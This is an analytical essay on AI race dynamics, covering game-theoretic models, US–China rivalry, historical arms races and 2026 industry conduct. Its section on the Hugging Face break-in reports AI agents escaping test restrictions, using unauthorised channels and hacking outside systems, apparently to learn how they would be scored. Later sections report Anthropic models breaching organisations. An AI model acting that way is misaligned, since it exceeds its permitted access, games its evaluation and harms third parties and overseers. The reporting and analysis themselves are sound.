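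Cross-ownership has other limits. Rushing by both companies remains stable until f reaches one half, so two companies already racing could exchange a quarter of their shares and keep racing. Owners may also have no say in whether a company rushes, as with Google at Anthropic. The people who do decide may want something that dividends cannot replace, such as fame or the power to direct the world's most capable system.

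People who want power would need a share of control to give up racing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposes designing AI systems that several companies and governments can oversee together, so that nobody has to win a race to have a say in how people first use them. It also warns that companies that share control might collude against the public. Shared control would probably reassure governments more than shared profits would, but it needs much more trust to set up.

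### What changes when rivals can respond

Real companies choose their speed repeatedly and can see some of what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms in that position, each able to speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

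The result depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety:

1. If the danger is low, the firms race. The extra profit is worth the risk, and no equilibrium keeps them at the pace of safety research.
2. If the danger is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt.
3. If the danger is high, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

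To state the limits between these cases, let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own AI improves, and β the rate at which it shrinks as the rival's improves. The lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth each firm gets if both race. The upper limit is (1 − g)α, which leaves out the harm they do to each other. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Two evenly matched firms would each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival committed to racing gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once. So it keeps racing, even though both firms would be better off pacing.

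In the middle case, the two firms can sustain an agreement to keep to the safe pace by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. The agreement is also easier to sustain when safety research is faster and when owners are patient enough to give weight to the larger risks that come later in a race.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have some advantages over real ones. They know exactly how far safety research has progressed, there are only two of them, and they agree about the danger. Companies that disagree about how great the danger is may also disagree about which of the three cases they are in. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits as a cost of disaster. Owners who also cared about the rest of the world would find it easier to hold back.

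*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much a common rule would slow AI development. In its calibrated model, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, and a rule binding all three would extend that to 69 months. If only one laboratory held back, the period would lengthen by much less. The White House accord would not slow the race, because it doesn't limit how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable, though its audits could still make the systems safer.

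These numbers rest on assumptions that nobody can check yet. The more relevant finding for the dispute over ownership is that the contest for the prize causes most of the extra danger. Removing it closes more than 90 percent of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and coordination. If that is even roughly right, dividing the winnings might make catastrophe much less likely, provided the people who set the pace care about their share.

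### Is the AI race a suicide race?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that winning a race to AGI would benefit no one. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues against a strategy that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called the entente, in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use its lead to win over or overpower the rest. Tegmark expects this strategy to make China race as well, and both sides to cut corners. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race, which both sides lose if either finishes, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. His reason is that he thinks engineers are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

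In the worked example, let h be the chance that a hasty winner's system is safe, which was previously set at 0.6. Mutual care is stable if h is no more than 0.9(1 − e/2). For bitter enemies (e = 1) the limit is 0.45, so even countries that hate each other could agree to be careful if haste is dangerous enough. But mutual haste is also stable for any h above zero, because a country facing a hasty rival still prefers some chance of a safe win to none. So even if Tegmark is right that h is practically zero, his argument works only if both governments believe it.

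Several readers who replied to the essay doubted that governments would believe this. One pointed out that plausible plans for controlling AGI exist, so the race isn't clearly suicidal, and that the hope of control will influence many of the people involved. Another noted that an American government could rationally race despite a high risk of an AI takeover if it was confident that China would race anyway. It would have to weigh the chance of a takeover, how bad a Chinese victory would be, and how much American restraint would affect China's choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models similar questions, including how large the winner's advantage is and how wide the gap is between the two countries, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

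A third reader described people who expect to study a dangerous AGI safely in a closed laboratory before anyone uses it. Telling them that AGI is dangerous might make them race harder, because they would want to study one before their enemies had one. Only evidence that it would escape from the laboratory would change their minds. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence of this, although OpenAI's agents were far from taking over anything.

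Some supporters of racing also fear permanent authoritarian rule more than they fear losing control of AI. Someone who thought a Chinese victory worse than a disaster would have an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues don't consider. Tegmark answered that even this person should not build a machine that nobody can control, because the United States could keep the controllable AI it has and continue to rely on deterrence. That is a good answer if AGI would be uncontrollable, but someone who sees an even chance of controlling it might still prefer to build it.

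Tegmark's own proposal is "tool AI". Each country would allow any AI system that met national safety standards and forbid AGI until its developers could show, with numbers, that they could control it. He thinks both governments would do this without a treaty, since neither the White House nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a domestic company to build something that could overthrow it. One reader asked what he would do if China's leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible. He repeated that abstaining was in their interest, which leaves the question open. Readers also complained that he had defined tool AI as AI that people can control. Permitting only such systems is sensible, but regulators would still need a way to identify them.

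### Against racing, even for the likely winner

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) tried to refute the case for racing without assuming that AGI would be uncontrollable. They first granted its main premises: that AGI is feasible soon, that it might let one country dominate all others, that national security depends on who gets there first, and that a rival is racing or probably will. They then changed the payoffs step by step. The table gives the payoffs for one country.

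| Step in the argument | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas and the last is a stag hunt.

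For the second row, they list five possible catastrophes: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that society cannot absorb, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Solving the technical problem of control would directly address only the first. They also answer the argument that speed helps safety researchers, who need more advanced models to study. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Fast development would also strain institutions such as parliaments, which cannot double their speed.

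With the third row's payoffs, a country does best by holding back only if it is certain that its rival will too, but with the last row's, it needs to think this only one-third likely. The exact fraction means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that readers should take the numbers only as a ranking. But they raise the payoff from 3 to 5 because they think countries could cooperate on safety and enforce agreements. Someone who doubts that China and the United States could do this would accept the third row's payoffs but not the last row's.

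In every row, a country does better by racing if its rival is going to race, at least on these numbers. The two philosophers take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race, but they add that human extinction might be much worse than foreign domination, which would strengthen the case for holding back even then. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too. Writing in July 2025, they saw governments spending little on advanced AI and concluded that no AGI race had begun. If one has begun since, their point about provoking a rival still holds, but persuading a country to stop racing is harder than persuading it not to start.

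### Is second place fatal?

Countries have much less reason to race if losing would be tolerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead would probably not be enough to dominate other countries. If AI improves through many levels, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Followers can learn from the leader's models, while each further step gets harder for the leader. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture.

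The follower could also steal the leader's model weights, since experts generally rated the AI companies' security at level two or three out of five, and only level five would stop the best-resourced spies. It could sabotage the leader's data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. These options make domination by the leader less likely, but they are poor reassurance, because the follower's survival would depend partly on its ability to start a war.

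The main objection is that AI might start improving itself so quickly that a lead of a few months would become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the leader would then be more likely to lose control of its own systems, and a country that doesn't control its AI cannot use it to dominate anyone. That is reasonable, but the possibility that the leader would also be destroyed would do little to reassure a country that had fallen behind.

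Even a mistaken fear of second place can cause a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development always scores more in any single round. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safety is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. In the experiment, falling behind nevertheless led players to make unsafe choices. A game for points is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that the most dangerous player may be the one that has just fallen into second place. Export controls that keep a rival behind could also push it toward unsafe development.

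Companies can usually survive falling behind in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each trailed at some point and kept their customers. States fear falling behind more, which is one reason to expect rival companies in one country to cooperate more easily than rival governments. Even so, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that competing companies may keep cutting their spending on safety in response to each other until winning is barely worthwhile.

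### Can rivals check each other's promises?

Cooperation in a stag hunt requires each side to trust the other, and inspection can replace some of that trust. Tegmark relies little on inspection because he expects each country to restrain itself. One of his readers objected that a government could impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its army. Each side would suspect the other of doing this, and the suspicion alone could start a race.

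Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely much more on checking and enforcement. Inspectors could find large data centres, but better algorithms are harder to monitor, and inspections could reveal secrets to a competitor. The two philosophers admit that few people have proposed concrete ways to enforce such an agreement other than severe economic sanctions. Another of Tegmark's readers expected enforcement to get harder. If training AGI became cheap enough for small private data centres and then home computers, a government would need extreme surveillance to enforce a ban. An agreement that works today might therefore work for only some years.

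Two-player models also leave out other developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any of them could succeed, the least cautious would decide the outcome for everyone. Most of those programmes could not afford to train a leading model today, so for now an agreement among a few companies and two governments would cover nearly all of the danger.

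Countries could also enforce restraint without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that each state threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about this proposal. It might gain time, but it works only if every leader already believes the threat, and a government that wrongly suspected a secret project might fire missiles at an ordinary data centre.

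Whether pacing lasts depends heavily on how quickly cheating would be caught. Fudenberg and Koh extended their model to companies that hide a new system for a while before releasing it, which lets a company that breaks an agreement build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough, and racing remains a possible outcome however short it is. Visibility makes firms safer here, unlike in the older model where ignorance did, because they can punish a rival they catch cheating. To catch cheating quickly, outsiders would need to see the systems companies run internally as well as the ones they sell. The American government's early-access tests give its officials part of that view for American models but none for Chinese ones.

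## Is the competition between the United States and China an arms race?

Many politicians in Washington call the competition with China an arms race, and those who do usually want the United States to build faster and regulate less. Political scientists define the term more narrowly. American officials can't see inside China's laboratories, so they have to guess what its developers are doing and why, and past rivalries suggest that governments often misjudge how hard the other side is racing.

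### What counts as an arms race?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as two or more countries increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of competition with each other rather than domestic politics. His definition also requires the countries to be roughly equal in strength and to shape their defence policies largely in response to each other. Wallace found that military budgets normally grew by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 percent, and sometimes as much as 25 percent, during an arms race.

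Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applied this test to military AI. The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and rivalry, but he concluded that they fail the one about spending. One independent estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent.

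A small share doesn't quite settle the question, because Wallace's test is about growth. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* uses a narrower count, in which the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. That is faster than in Wallace's arms races, but spending on any new technology grows quickly at first, and Wallace measured whole military budgets. China's official defence budget has grown by about 7 percent a year in the 2020s. In January 2026 Trump called for raising the US defence budget from about $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2027. That increase would easily pass Wallace's threshold, though most of the money would go to things other than AI.

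The table compares the AI competition with the best-known arms race, between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Are the rivals comparable, and do they react to each other? | Yes | Yes, at least in part |
| Who pays for most of it? | Governments, for defence | Companies, for profit |
| What is it for? | War and deterrence | Almost anything, including war |
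| Can each side count what the other has? | Yes, once satellites could photograph missile sites | Large data centres, but not what the models can do |
| How long did the follower take to catch up? | Four years for the first Soviet bomb | Often a few months |
| Is there a finish line? | No | None that people agree on |

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They also agree that the competition could include an arms race in military uses of AI.

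In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) also object to the word "race". The space race ended when Americans walked on the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson see no comparable moment for AI. They add that a leader's progress often helps its rivals advance. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Companies also train models on the answers of a rival's models, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

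Some technologies spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have given their makers decades-long leads, because building them requires expensive factories and skills that nobody has written down. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of those chips, so a country that copied every published idea could still lack the computing power to use them. Rapid self-improvement by AI could still create something like a finish line, but Arbel and Tokson expect limits on hardware and electricity to slow that improvement.

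### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks the rivalry is better described as a security dilemma, the term Robert Jervis used in 1978 for the problem that many of the steps a country takes to protect itself make other countries less safe. An AI system that finds weaknesses in American software so that engineers can fix them could also find weaknesses in Chinese software. Even if neither country wants a war, Beijing cannot be sure how Washington will use the system, so it builds a similar one, which gives Washington a new reason to worry.

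Making a rival less secure isn't always a mistake, because it may deter an attack, as the political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out. But it backfires if the rival responds and both countries end up poorer or in more danger than before.

Scharre worries mainly about speed. If one army lets machines choose targets faster than a person could, its enemy may have to do the same, and both could lose the ability to stop a battle from spreading. Automated trading has caused sudden crashes in financial markets in a similar way. A regulator can make everyone on a stock exchange halt, but no authority above governments can make them halt.

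Haste can also weaken testing. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor, so the case shows that armed forces will cut testing to save time, but not that rivalry makes them do it.

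### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between countries from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that took place during an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71. Paul Diehl objected in 1983 that Wallace had counted the same wars repeatedly by splitting the two world wars into many pairs of countries. When Diehl corrected for this and measured military build-ups differently, only a quarter of the disputes during mutual build-ups led to war, and about three-quarters of the wars had begun without a mutual build-up.

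Later studies by Susan Sample found that arms build-ups made war more likely before 1945 but not clearly afterwards, perhaps because nuclear weapons made leaders more cautious. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since governments buy more weapons when they already expect to fight. The research justifies some concern about arms races, but it doesn't show that they usually end in war.

A sudden change in expectations about AI may be more dangerous than years of rising budgets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that states have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared that a rival was about to become much stronger. Because nobody can measure AI capabilities reliably, each side might also believe it would win. There are good reasons to doubt that such a war will start soon, since most leaders would probably dismiss a warning about superintelligence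 as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But in 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A crisis over Taiwan is a likely setting for a similar gamble because of the island's chip factories.

### Two rivals that were not as close as they seemed

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and scientists who had fled Hitler reasonably feared that he would get a bomb first. But in 1942 the German army concluded that it could not have a bomb in time to affect the war, and the country's physicists were left with a small research programme. The Americans did not know this until November 1944, when one of their intelligence teams found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb.

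The scientist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test, and the United States used the bomb on Japan, which had no serious nuclear weapons programme. By then the project had other purposes. The bomb might shorten the war in the Pacific, and the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, later testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since his first weeks in charge.

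Few elected politicians could ask whether the original reason for the Manhattan Project still applied. The few senior members of Congress who knew about it helped hide its funding in the military budget. Harry Truman, as a senator investigating wartime spending, agreed in 1943 to stop asking about the plutonium works at Hanford. He knew little more as vice president, and got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president. Better-informed politicians might well have continued the project. But the government needed much less reason to continue once it had hired the staff and built the factories.

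In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence predicted that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about his missile factories. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and the Air Force used it to ask for more missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had satellite photographs and had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own force, partly because the Cuban crisis had exposed its weakness. The mistaken American estimate may therefore have helped to start an arms race.

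### A race that was real

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War came from a real rivalry, not a misunderstanding. German laws of 1898 and 1900 committed the country to a large battle fleet, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, openly aimed it at Britain. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a new kind of battleship that made older ones obsolete. Because these included Britain's own, Germany had a chance to catch up. Both countries then built the new ships as fast as they could afford.

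Even here, Britain overestimated its rival. In 1909 its government feared that Germany was secretly speeding up battleship construction and ordered eight battleships instead of four. The extra German ships never appeared. Overestimating Germany was probably the better mistake, because Britain depended on imported food and could lose a war by losing control of the sea, while four unnecessary battleships only cost money. Britain kept its lead, and by 1912 Germany was moving money from its navy to its army. War broke out in 1914 over a crisis in the Balkans, although fear of the German fleet had already pushed Britain towards France and Russia.

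Three well-known cases can't show how often governments misjudge whether a rival is racing them, but they do suggest looking for direct evidence of the rival's programme. Tirpitz's programme was written into law, and anyone could count the ships in his dockyards, whereas the German bomb and the Soviet missiles existed mainly in American estimates. A mistake about AI could also be more dangerous, because a system that a company rushed out to beat an imaginary rival might endanger the company's own country, which an unnecessary battleship did not.

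### What China says it wants

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and many American fears about a race date from then. China's main current plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer reported. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, mostly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China said it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but did not promise to develop it first. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more naturally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

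Official plans are weak evidence about a secretive government, since a state that wanted to build AGI first might not announce it. What China has built is better evidence. Transformer found no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme for AGI would need to do. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the two countries also do not yet treat AI with the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

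Some evidence does suggest that China is trying to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build it. Beijing has reportedly told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and it blocked Meta's purchase of an AI company with Chinese founders. But governments may impose such restrictions for any technology they regard as strategically important, such as chips or batteries, so the restrictions don't necessarily show that Beijing is pursuing AGI.

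The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and world dominance a "dangerous fiction", promoted almost entirely by people and organisations linked to the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the existing race to AGI as mainly one between American companies. The public record so far fits that description better than it fits a race between governments. But China's aims could change quickly if its leaders came to believe what many Americans already say about AGI.

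### Money, chips and models

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference because private investment leaves out Chinese state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, or about $17 billion a year, which is more than Stanford's figure for all of China. But even if China's total were five times Stanford's figure, it would be less than a quarter of the American figure.

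Although the United States has spent 23 times as much as China on AI, its lead in model performance is much smaller. In Stanford's comparison, based on which chatbot's answers people preferred, the best American model was only about 3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. This measure probably understates the American lead in harder tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and American companies have released stronger models since. Chinese developers have kept up partly by using chips more efficiently and by learning from American models.

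How strong China looks also depends on which figures people choose. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that a clever selection from so many statistics can support any story, and says that American companies employ twice as many AI researchers. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that China produces about half of the world's AI researchers, installs 54 percent of industrial robots worldwide and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. These figures could all be correct, and together they suggest that China is well placed to use AI widely but less well placed to train the largest models, because it lacks advanced chips.

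### Is it dangerous to come second?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, and fears that China's government would use it to make authoritarian rule permanent. Several American officials hold a version of this view. Vice President J.D. Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI. Secretary of War Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI systems not doing what people intend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that the American lead was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent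 says* (2026).

The argument for racing can hold even if China is not racing today. Aschenbrenner predicted that China's government would start to take AGI seriously later, and that the United States would then need whatever lead it had. If Washington waited for proof of a secret Chinese programme, it might find out too late. This is a fair point, because the Manhattan Project shows how little one government can know about another's research. But a crash programme in AI would be easier to spot than a few physicists in a laboratory, because it would need data centres. With its large advantage in computing, the United States probably has time to watch for one before it gives up safety tests.

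Wanting to stay ahead also doesn't justify weaker safety rules. A government could restrict chip exports and protect model weights from spies while requiring its own companies to test their models thoroughly. But American politicians and lobbyists often treat staying ahead and loosening safety rules as one policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms-race story as a political tool that limits regulation at home and reduces international agreements to unenforceable statements of principle. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

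Companies have also used the story of an arms race to ask for money. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later decided it was just a sales pitch. The Air Force had a similar interest in the missile gap. But commercial interests also push the other way. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips in China, says export controls are misguided and that America wins by sharing its technology.

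Scharre, Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Arbel and Tokson all warn that talk of a race could make governments behave as if there were one. There is some evidence that this is happening. One Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. American limits on chip sales, which began in 2022, have given China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Bessent says China now orders few of the H200 chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is building up its own industry. But China had been spending heavily on chip-making for years before the limits, so American policy probably sped up an existing programme.

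### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Whether the two governments can talk about AI is another test of how far the rivalry has gone. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little followed. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

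In Washington in September, they said that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and hold the next round of talks in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Bessent said the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If they did, the US government would get its first official look at how China tests its models.

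On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Three days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that a person should always be involved before AI takes any major military action. This goes further than the 2024 agreement and addresses Scharre's fear about the speed of war. But Bessent was describing a conversation, and he did not say what counts as "major". Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy a target without a person's explicit permission, and the agreement might not cover them.

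Neither government appears to have published results from the November round of talks. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, while its Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate against the new chip limits. Rivals can cooperate while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up their hotline in 1963 but kept building missiles for decades.

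VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share through the channel. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country. Australia, an American ally, says an OpenAI agent has already got into one of its government health data portals.

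## Have rival AI companies cut corners or held back?

Officials in Washington have to guess what Chinese laboratories are doing, but American AI companies published a good deal about their own conduct in 2026. One company withdrew a safety promise, AI agents escaped from tests, and the two leading developers paused some of their training and called for the industry to slow down. This record is a rough test of the claim that competition forces developers to neglect safety. A single pause that set a company back would refute the strong version of the claim, that no company can hold back unless its rivals do too, but a few pauses would be only weak evidence against the milder version, that rivals take less care than they would if they could act together.

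### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Other developers wrote similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them.

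Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It instead contains a roadmap for safety work, risk reports with some outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's list of versions includes three more revisions by the end of May, which shows how easily a developer can rewrite a voluntary promise.

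Anthropic openly blamed competition for narrowing its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

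Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise is the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company itself gave competition as the reason for an embarrassing decision. But competition is also a convenient excuse, and withdrawing a promise is not the same as training an unsafe model. The withdrawal still did some harm by itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some no longer believed any laboratory's safety commitments. If each developer will be careful only when it trusts its rivals to be careful, as in a stag hunt, that loss of trust makes a race more likely even if Anthropic continues to behave well.

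Anthropic's argument is also stronger against long pauses than short ones. A company that stopped for two years would probably lose its influence over the industry, but one that stopped for a few weeks could catch up.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards reduced. The models were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around that restriction, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. The agents also hacked four other services, according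 to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The best evidence of corner-cutting is OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates this behaviour to May, more than two months before the attack. OpenAI concluded that it had failed at alignment as much as at security.

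Ignoring warnings is careless, but it doesn't show that competition caused the carelessness. The contractors at the Hanford plutonium works had no commercial rivals and still let radioactive waste leak. To show that the race made OpenAI careless, one would need something like a message telling staff to ignore an alarm because Anthropic was about to release a better model.

Outsiders also saw only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. For the two months of earlier warnings, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own 37-page report.

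Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. The two rivals may have made similar mistakes within months of each other because both were moving too fast. It may also be that neither had tested such skilled agents before and both underestimated them.

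### Four pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work at least twice between August and the end of the year:

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What rivals did around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the coming Astra model had dangerous hacking skills | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Meta released Muse Glimmer and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 |
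| Anthropic, August | Followed breaches by its own models | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some training too |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI was training again and called for shared standards |

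OpenAI's two-week pause in August affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that the company used the time to strengthen and test its research environments. Smaller training runs continued, as did work on products for customers. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says it began rewriting its main safety policy. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

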